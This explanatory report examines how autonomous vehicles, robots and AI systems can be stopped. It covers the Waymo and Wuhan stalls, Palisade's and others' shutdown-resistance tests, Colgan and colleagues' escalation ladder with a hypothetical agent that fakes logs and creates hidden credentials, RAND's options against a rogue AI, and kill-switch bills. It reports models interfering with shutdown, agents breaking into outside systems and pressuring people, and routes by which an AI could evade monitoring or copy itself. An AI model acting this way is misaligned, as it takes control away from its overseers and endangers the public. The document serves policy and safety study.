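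In March, Waymo director Chinmay Jain told the city's Board of Supervisors that the late rise was due to the scale of the blackout by evening, combined with the software's caution at junctions where every signal was dark, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the cars met more such junctions, they sent more requests than the remote staff could answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile phone networks also failed in the power cut, but Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests.

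Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. It had at first refused to give the commission this figure, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Some cars stopped more than once, so accounts of the March hearing that mention more than 1,500 stalled cars confuse stops with cars. The figure also includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. After more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The remaining 60 or so are consistent with the 62 cars that Waymo's own crews or tow trucks had to fetch, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

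The count of stops doesn't show how long they lasted, so a car that blocked a junction for an hour counts the same as one that paused for two minutes. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports that Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. At least three of them hindered the emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

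City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency workers 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, a California law has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, said her colleagues had become "default roadside assistance" for the company.

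The cars waited when their software wasn't confident enough to proceed, as their designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. Waymo's manager for incident response said the company did not immediately cancel trips because its protocol is to get passengers safely to their destinations. That is reasonable, since a passenger let out on a dark street may be worse off than one in a slow car. The power company's forecasts of when the lights would return were also too optimistic. Still, Waymo took 55 minutes to suspend the service after the rise in requests, and this didn't clear the streets because the cars still had to get through dark junctions to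 reach a depot or a parking space.

### Why the remote staff could not keep up

Waymo's remote workers answer specific requests from the cars' software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can accept or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars request help. US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often this happens, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

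Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, each car requests help once every two hours, and each request takes one person a minute to handle. That makes 500 requests an hour, enough to occupy about eight people. If the requests come at random times, cars would wait just over a minute on average with nine people on duty, and about three seconds with 12. A company with 12 people on duty would seem to have plenty of spare capacity.

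Now suppose a blackout makes each car request help ten times as often, or once every 12 minutes of driving. If the cars kept moving, they would send 5,000 requests an hour, enough to occupy about 83 people. The team of 12 can answer only 720. Cars pile up at junctions, but the queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting car sends no further requests. If M cars are still moving, they send M/12 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing when

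M/12 = 12, or M = 144

The other 856 cars are then standing still, each waiting about 71 minutes for an answer. Half the fleet would stop in the first 11 minutes, so managers would have very little time to react.

Doubling the team to 24 would still leave 712 cars waiting. Reducing the requests works much better, since the original 12 people could easily handle the normal rate. The model leaves out the cars' effect on each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies technology, some Waymo cars were blocking others, so someone might have had to free particular cars first. This is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

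Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, which should help staff notice the problem earlier. At the March hearing it said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

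If cars ask for confirmation less often, they cross more dark junctions without a person checking. Waymo introduced the confirmations as an extra precaution in its early days, and the thousands of successful crossings in December are a fair argument for relaxing them. Remote workers can also be wrong. According to Markey's staff, federal investigators found that one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

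But the new setting helps only in blackouts. In November 2026 several Waymo cars stalled in flooded San Francisco streets, as Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports. Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities by August, and its cars kept meeting situations nobody had prepared them for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Requiring a car to move to the roadside after a set time in a junction would cover more of these cases, provided the car can get there safely by itself.

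### The stoppage in Wuhan

In San Francisco, a problem outside the cars caused them to stop, and most drove on once they received an answer or the traffic cleared. On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars run by Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. The city's police confirmed the stoppage and said the preliminary cause was a system malfunction, The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026) reports. A traffic officer said in a video that it affected at least 100 cars, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online.

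The doors opened, but some passengers were reluctant to get out into heavy traffic. EVMagz reports that some of the cars had stopped on elevated highways, where passengers had nowhere to walk. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers waited for hours and that videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Police reported no injuries. Some passengers filmed themselves calling customer service and getting no reply, much as San Francisco's dispatchers had waited on hold.

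Customer service staff told local media that the network was at fault, but Baidu had not confirmed this in the days after the stoppage. If the staff were right, the cars could not reach the roadside once they lost their connection. Markey's staff raise the same doubt about American companies, whose cars typically pull over when they lose contact with remote staff. That works only if the car can find a safe place without remote help.

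### A robot dog and its off switch

The cars in both cities stopped when people wanted them to move. Palisade Research, the group that tested whether AI models could copy themselves to other machines, has studied the opposite problem in a robot. The group's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and returned movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action.

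The model saw a person press the button and interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to give a good idea of how often this would happen with the real robot. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made interference less common but did not end it.

The main objection is that the model had conflicting instructions. It had a task to finish, and a shutdown would prevent that. Researchers at Google DeepMind made this argument about Palisade's earlier tests, which involved no robot. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, they thought ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did.

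Those earlier tests, more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, partly support the objection. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews them and finds the resistance unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when it was told that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

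Clearer instructions don't always work, though. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) report in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models in their tests interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. A robot's manufacturer would naturally put such an instruction in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer sets before any user arrives. To the researchers' surprise, models obeyed the instruction less often when it was there.

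Confusion about priorities explains the results better than a drive to survive does. But a working robot is nearly always in the middle of a task when somebody presses its stop button, so this confusion could arise in almost any emergency. The person pressing the button has no time to reword the instructions.

Tests on software agents may not reveal the problem. *ShutdownMod* (2026), an evaluation of seven models on programming tasks, checks whether an agent complies with a shutdown request it has received, but not whether it would try to stop someone from sending one. A model could pass every time and still interfere when it sees someone about to press a shutdown button.

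The dog's button was not an emergency stop under IEC 60204-1, because it left the robot running until its next action. A button wired into the motors' power supply would have stopped the dog in all ten trials, whatever the model did. If the robot has to crouch first, a small separate controller can make it crouch, with a timer to cut the power, so that the stop never depends on the language model.

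### One flaw in a thousand machines

Machines in a fleet usually run the same software, so one flaw can affect all of them at once. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on any given day, independently of the others. About one robot a day breaks down, and a single repair van can cope. Now suppose instead that the robots share a flaw that has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of stopping them all. The average is still one breakdown per day, but all 1,000 happen together, about once in three years, and one van can't handle them. The chance of two years without a breakdown is about 48 per cent (0.999⁷³⁰ ≈ 0.48), so a clean record of that length would not show that the fleet is safe.

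A network fault works the same way if the machines need a connection to keep going. So does an unwanted tendency in a model. If the model from Palisade's experiment controlled all 1,000 robots, each would have the same tendency to interfere with its shutdown. If a single event then led people to press every button, hundreds of robots might fail to shut down.

Sharing software also lets a company correct every machine at once. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after some of its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. Companies can reduce the risk of a bad update by installing it on a few machines first, but such a trial is unlikely to reveal a flaw that appears only in rare conditions, such as a blackout across a third of a city.

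A hardware stop on each machine limits the harm because it doesn't use the shared software or the network, so no single failure can disable all the stops. The person next to a malfunctioning robot can press the button and see whether the robot has stopped, without having to work out which program is responsible, find out where it is running or wait on hold. The fault remains in the other 999 robots, each of which needs somebody nearby to press its button, so the company still has to correct the software.

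A stop button has to suit the machine. In a driverless car on a motorway, the passenger's button should make the car brake and pull over before cutting the power, and a simple backup system should be able to brake if the main software has failed. If a car is already blocking an ambulance, a stop button doesn't help, and emergency workers need a way to release the car and move it by hand, as they did with two of Waymo's cars in December. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars, but they can move only the cars they can reach, and the time they spend doing so delays their response to the emergency.

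## Cutting the power or the network connection

A stop button works on a robot because someone can reach it and it cuts power to the motors. Many people think an AI system in a data centre can be stopped the same way. Chips stop computing almost at once without power, and a model can't affect anything outside its computer without a network connection. If this argument is right, it holds however capable the system is, because the person who opens the circuit breaker doesn't need to understand the model, outwit it or get its agreement.

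Cutting the power or the network connection can often work. USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, as saying that shutting down a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy". Early in 2026, an AI agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on agent safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her instructions to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that she had to do the digital equivalent of pulling the plug, which stopped it.

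But Yue was watching when the deletions began, she could reach the computer, and stopping the agent did no damage. Anyone who relies on unplugging a dangerous AI has to assume that people will find it in time, that they can reach the hardware it runs on, and that stopping it will do less harm than letting it run.

Each of these assumptions can fail. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a crisis exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack, and officials can't cut the power to an attacker they haven't identified. The hardware may also be hard to reach. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The harm from stopping a system depends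 on what people use it for. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control once people connect them to important decisions.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, gave USA Today a further objection. The software around a model can send its requests to another provider if the first one refuses, and to a Chinese model if every American one does. Since this software may be only 20 to 30 lines long and can sit anywhere, he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the system. That conclusion goes too far, because the software needs an account with each new provider, somebody has to pay for it, and each provider can refuse. But he's right that cutting off one provider may not be enough.

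### Six levels of response

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly, and placed a power cut last among six responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

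| Level | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
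| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Transit providers, internet exchanges, the operator of the building | Many private companies must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

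The early levels have already failed. OpenAI took weeks to act on its agents' message board and was then slow to find every running version of its research model.

Level 5 is difficult because it needs many companies to act. Suppose eight network providers serve a building, and each has a 95 per cent chance of cutting its line within an hour of receiving an order. The chance that all eight do so is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent. If one line stays up, the agent may be slower but is still connected. The building's operator could instead unplug the agent's machines from all eight lines, which is another reason to prefer level 4.

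Colgan and colleagues give four situations in which the earlier levels might all fail: the developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer may be unable to act, the system may have turned its own credentials and monitoring against the people running it, or people may not agree quickly enough that control is lost. They warn that a capable system could cause all four at once by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, likewise counts politics and persuasion among the advantages AI systems could have over people.

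No incident so far has gone like that, although the agent in AISI's tests invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. Ordinary hesitation alone can cause a long delay. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's staff let the test continue without any agent talking them into it.

### An agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues consider cutting the power to a moderately dangerous system that runs somewhere identifiable but that its developer can't switch off. The case for doing so doesn't depend on an emergency that threatens civilisation, when officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside.

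In their example, a developer licenses a closed model to a medium-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a *colocation* data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. The licence covers what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the finished agent or its hardware, so level 3 fails.

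Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments that look like consulting fees. Level 1 fails because the agent gives the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. Level 2 fails because the agent creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach.

The remaining option is the operator of the building, which can switch off the agent's racks without knowing anything about the agent's credentials. It may hesitate, because the tenant pays its bills, has clean-looking logs and may sue if the accusation proves false. A responsible operator would probably still act within a day or so once hospitals began reporting break-ins. Cutting power from the electricity grid would become relevant in this example only if the operator were unusually stubborn or unreachable.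 Colgan and colleagues call a grid cut "at best a weak backstop" and think a court order is the realistic route if the companies won't act.

A grid cut would also shut down other customers' computers in the building. If the building draws 30 megawatts and the agent's racks use 200 kilowatts of that, the cut would stop 149 kilowatts of other customers' computing for every kilowatt of the agent's. Some of those customers could be hospitals that the agent had attacked, which would need their systems to recover from the attack.

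The agent might also copy itself to another machine. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly set themselves up elsewhere, and say that unplugging is unlikely to work against one that can. In Palisade's tests, copying took at most an hour under easy conditions, and the agent in the example has weeks.

### Who may order the power off

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including difficulty physically locating the agent, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

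The law is uncertain partly because Congress gave American officials emergency powers over electricity in order to maintain supply. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate and deliver electricity in an emergency, and secretaries have mostly used it to keep power stations open. Using it to cut off one customer would be a new interpretation, which that customer could challenge in court. The Communications Act lets the president close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but no president has used it to shut down the internet.

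States are developing more direct controls over data centres. According to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*, a Texas law of June 2025 required regulators to set standards for disconnecting large power users in a grid emergency. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, proposed not guaranteeing service to some new data centres in an emergency. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities include in their approval of a data centre a right to reduce or temporarily cut its electricity.

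These measures could usefully give utilities the equipment and procedures to disconnect a data centre at short notice. But they are meant for electricity shortages, for instance in a heatwave. A data centre can give the grid all the relief it needs by switching to its own generators, which keep every computer running.

Bills that would require AI developers to have an off switch don't fill this gap either. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, thinks even who decides remains dangerously unclear.

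### Backup power and the courts

Data centres have backup power so that losing the grid doesn't stop them. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

The best-known example of a large switch to backup power occurred in Northern Virginia in July 2024. A fault on a transmission line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and protective equipment at about 60 data centres automatically switched them to their own power within seconds. The data centres had been drawing some 1,500 megawatts, and the sudden fall in demand left the grid operators with far too much electricity. An official who disconnected a cluster of that size without warning would cause the same problem for the grid, and the computers would keep running on backup power.

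Batteries typically supply power until the diesel generators start, and the generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Uptime Institute's design standard calls for at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one or two days, with contracts for further deliveries. A power cut could therefore take two days to stop the computers, or longer if fuel deliveries continue.

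A court can act faster than that in an emergency. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes without hearing the other side. The FBI had such an order when it took over the Coreflood botnet in 2011, but investigators had already prepared the case and could tell the judge exactly which servers they wanted.

Ordinary cases take far longer. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's xAI over the gas turbines that power its Colossus 2 data centre near Memphis, alleging that the company had no permits for them. Batt (2026), in *Environmental Lawsuits Present Roadblock for the AI Data Center Boom*, reports that the NAACP requested a preliminary injunction against the turbines in May. The judge refused to dismiss the case on 30 October but had not yet ruled on the injunction, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP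 suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The request for provisional relief had therefore been pending for at least five months. A pollution case is a poor guide to how fast a judge would act against a rogue AI, but it gives an idea of how long a ruling can take when a company with good lawyers contests every point.

The hours of backup power add to the time a court needs to order the power cut, because the generators start only after somebody has carried out the order. The table assumes that a judge signs an emergency order within one day and that the site has fuel for two days.

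| Order | Time to get it | Time on backup power | Computers stop after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency order to the operator, covering the generators | 1 day | None | 1 day |
| Emergency order to the utility only | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days |
| Contested injunction against the utility | At least 5 months | 2 days | At least 5 months |
| Emergency order to the utility, where the site has its own gas turbines | 1 day | As long as gas arrives | No fixed limit |

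A court order should name the operator and cover the generators. An operator that obeys can switch off the servers directly. The utility needs to cut the power only if the operator defies the court, and then someone may also have to stop fuel deliveries or send officers into the building.

Colossus 2 is a real example of the kind of site in the last row. Its power plant has at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, according to the NAACP's complaint. Disconnecting the data centre from the grid would leave the turbines running. Officials would have to order xAI to turn them off or get a gas company to shut off the supply. The turbines are in Mississippi and the data centre is in Tennessee, so officials from both states might be involved.

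The Justice Department argued that these turbines were too important to national security to stop, according to SAN's *Feds defend xAI data center’s noisy turbines, citing national security*. On 19 October, the judge rejected the department's attempt to end the lawsuit, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports. The government could change its position within hours if it believed a rogue AI was running at such a site, but the company's lawyers could then quote the government's earlier arguments against a shutdown.

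### RAND's last resorts

A power cut at one site can't stop a system that already runs all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures for that worst case that the United States might be able to take quickly by itself and that could have worldwide reach. He assumed that the AI is spreading globally, or soon will be, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government.

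| Option | Expected effect | Collateral damage | Vermeer's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions high above the earth | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids, to a very uncertain extent | Loss of electricity, communications and computing, and possibly nuclear war | May not be a viable option |
| Internet shutdown | Slows the AI's copying and coordination | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces | Unlikely to be complete, and would contain the AI without removing it |
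| Software that fights the rogue AI | Takes computing power away from it or deletes it | Less destructive, but the software might also escape control | Relatively more promising, but highly speculative |

### A high-altitude pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces no blast on the ground, but its electromagnetic pulse creates high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, which may be enough to destroy small components. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field tenfold, leaving 50 volts. Large data centres may well have this protection by accident, so the most likely targets could also be among the hardest to damage.

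The field from each explosion would exceed 75 per cent of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate.

The pulse also has to harm the AI more than the people fighting it. Vermeer thinks it might do more damage to power lines than to computers. People would then have no electricity, while an AI with shielded machines or stored backups might recover. If officials knew where the AI's data centres were, they could cut the power there or send someone to the building instead. Otherwise, they would have to damage whole continents without knowing whether that would stop the AI.

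### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet, and all of them are difficult because nobody controls it. The largest networks could stop exchanging routing information, but the United States would need to control nearly all of them at once, and most are probably foreign. When one of these networks failed for about five hours in August 2020, worldwide traffic fell by only about 3.5 per cent.

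The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks easier to stop, but stopping it might not cut off an AI. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If the root servers stopped, most lookups would keep working for about a day because many computers keep copies of the translations. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names, which exist mainly for people's convenience.

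The remaining method is to disconnect cables and *internet exchanges*, the buildings where networks pass traffic to each other. There are more than a thousand exchanges and over 600 undersea cables, in service or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would carry some of the rest. Northern Virginia has one of the largest concentrations of exchanges. The data centres there switched automatically to backup power in 2024, so cutting grid power might not stop them.

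Governments have shut down the internet in their own countries many times, which gives some idea of what is possible. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's main providers went offline within about 20 minutes of each other, and roughly 90 per cent of the country's networks disappeared from the internet for five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. In November 2019, Iran took about a day to cut its connections to around 5 per cent of normal. Afghanistan's Taliban government cut off the whole country for about two days from 29 September 2025, which disrupted flights, banks and aid work.

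A government with power over a few providers can isolate a country in about 20 minutes to a day. Egypt had only a handful of major providers, while the United States has thousands of networks, owned by companies that would want to see a legal order first.

Even these shutdowns had gaps. One Egyptian provider, which served the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Iran kept many domestic services running on its internal network, which an AI system inside the country could also have used. None of these governments was trying to stop a program, and computers in their data centres could keep working. The shutdowns also had little effect on the internet in other countries. They are therefore good evidence that a state could contain a system confined to its territory, but weak evidence that anyone could stop one that had spread across many countries.

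A shutdown would also hinder the clean-up. People would have to find and delete every copy of the AI without using the internet to coordinate or to send out a correction. The campaigns against Conficker and Coreflood both depended on an internet connection.

### Software against software

Vermeer considers two kinds of program that might fight a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power to keep the AI from using it. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue system and delete it.

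Both the hunter and the vermin would have to break into computers and keep themselves running there, and the vermin would also have to change themselves to survive. The same abilities make a rogue AI dangerous. An off switch would make the vermin safer, but the rogue AI might find and use it. A hunter that stays under human control might be too restricted to beat a rogue AI that has no restrictions. The hunter's main advantage is hardware, because a government could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computers it could take over.

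Something much simpler happened in August 2003, when a worm called Welchia spread through Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its author seems to have meant well and gave it an expiry date. But it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged the US Navy's internal network and disrupted Air Canada's check-in. The idea isn't absurd, since Welchia removed Blaster from many computers, but it also caused much of the damage people were hoping to avoid, even though Blaster could not change itself or fight back.

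### How far RAND's conclusions reach

Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably can't deal with a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. He stresses preventing such a crisis and recommends that governments plan and coordinate before one happens. With agreements in place, many countries could take local measures at the same time, which he expects to work better than drastic action by one country. For cases where regaining control would be impossible, and not just extremely costly, Gruetzemacher wants money spent beforehand on resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems it can attack.

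The study leaves open the possibility that unplugging an AI could sometimes work. Vermeer left out cutting the power to data centres because he was looking for measures with global reach, but he says such local measures are likely to be critical to an overall strategy. His objections also depend on how capable the AI is. For instance, he doubts that shutting down the internet's naming system would work, because a clever AI could manage without names. A less capable AI might not, but officials could probably stop it without shutting down the internet. Global measures would make sense only against a system that is too widespread for local measures to stop but not capable enough to get around global ones, and there may never be such a system.

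### Systems that depend on a few large sites

People who favour unplugging can rightly reply that the most capable models need enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, and that nobody can hide a site that draws as much power as a city. A few companies own most of these sites, and officials know where they are.

The argument that people can cut the power is strongest for training. Training one of the largest models can draw hundreds of megawatts, and cutting the power stops it. The argument is also strong for closed models that have never left their developer's control. These may run in many buildings, but the developer can stop them all with software, or cut the power if the software fails. OpenAI's agents were in this position in July 2026.

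Cutting the power is a much weaker control once somebody has a copy of a model and only needs to run it. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to see. The two servers needed to run one of the largest open models draw roughly 20 kilowatts between them, about as much as 17 American homes use on average. A site that draws one gigawatt uses 50,000 times as much. An electricity company wouldn't notice two extra servers in an office building, and a small model on a single chip uses less power than an electric kettle.

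| System | Electricity needed | Would a power cut work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading model in training | Often hundreds of megawatts | Yes, at one or a few known sites |
| A closed model on its developer's servers | Many megawatts across several sites | Yes, but the developer can act sooner |
| 1,000 copies of the largest open model | About 20 megawatts | Yes, if they are together in one data centre |
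| One copy of the largest open model | About 20 kilowatts | Only if someone knows which building it is in |
| A small open model on one chip | Under 1 kilowatt | Only if someone finds the machine |

For the cases in the last two rows, the electricity supply hardly matters, because anyone who finds the machine can turn it off. But the reply still partly applies. If operators shut down the large sites or refused to rent out their chips, a rogue system might survive on a few small machines, but it couldn't run thousands of powerful copies or train a stronger successor. That would limit the damage and give people time to look for the remaining copies.

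Shutting down a whole site would disrupt email, payments and hospital records for millions of people, because these services share sites with AI systems. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) mentions this interdependence as one of the obstacles to an abrupt shutdown. An operator can reduce the disruption by keeping AI chips on separate circuits, so that staff can cut power to the chips while other services keep running. Staff would need to practise this and make sure that the backup generators don't restore power to the chips a few seconds later.

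## Laws and official guidance that require an off switch

Staff can cut power to AI chips quickly only if their company has installed the circuits and rehearsed using them, and companies may be reluctant to pay for either. In 2026 American lawmakers proposed several bills that would require AI developers to be able to switch off their models, but none had passed by late November. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

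### What the House bill covers

The bill applies to a company that offers outsiders an AI system if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing, at US cloud prices, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

The revenue test may leave new models uncovered in the year they are released. A model released in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so on a literal reading the law would not apply to it until 2028. By then, many customers might already have moved to its successor. The Department of Homeland Security could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

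Under the bill, a covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill doesn't define "shut down" or mention training, which is when ROME mined cryptocurrency.

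The bill doesn't deal with copies outside the developer's control either. If a model gained access to its own weights without permission, that would count as a loss of control, and the government could order the developer to act. But the developer couldn't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A company that only publishes weights for download would probably fall outside the bill, since it runs no service for customers and may earn nothing from them.

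### When the government could step in

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could issue an order after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. Others involve no damage, such as when a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal nobody intended. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and the department would get no direct access to the company's servers.

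The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would verify this through an audit or inspection. Requiring confirmation is a strength because people often neglect to check that a system has stopped. But the bill does not require a test before an emergency. It only requires the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. It also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer might therefore avoid a fine even if its switch failed the first time it was needed.

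The fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so defying an order could cost it less than obeying one that closed most of its business. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder for a company to treat as a business expense.

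The bill's most serious weakness is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach at Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked another company, but the wording is unclear, so the bill might not have covered the breach. It also might not have covered the break-ins during Anthropic's tests or the attack on an open-source project during AISI's.

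Some exclusion is reasonable because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and every such result could otherwise count as an incident. Congress could still prevent that by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

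### The Senate bill and California's plan

The AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but leave companies to decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy tried to speed up the bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul of Kentucky refused and proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. A kill switch would have helped in July, when OpenAI wanted to stop its agents and lacked the tools, but the bill would not compel a developer that refused to use one.

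Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Unlike Lieu's bill, it covers development and would let officials act before an incident.

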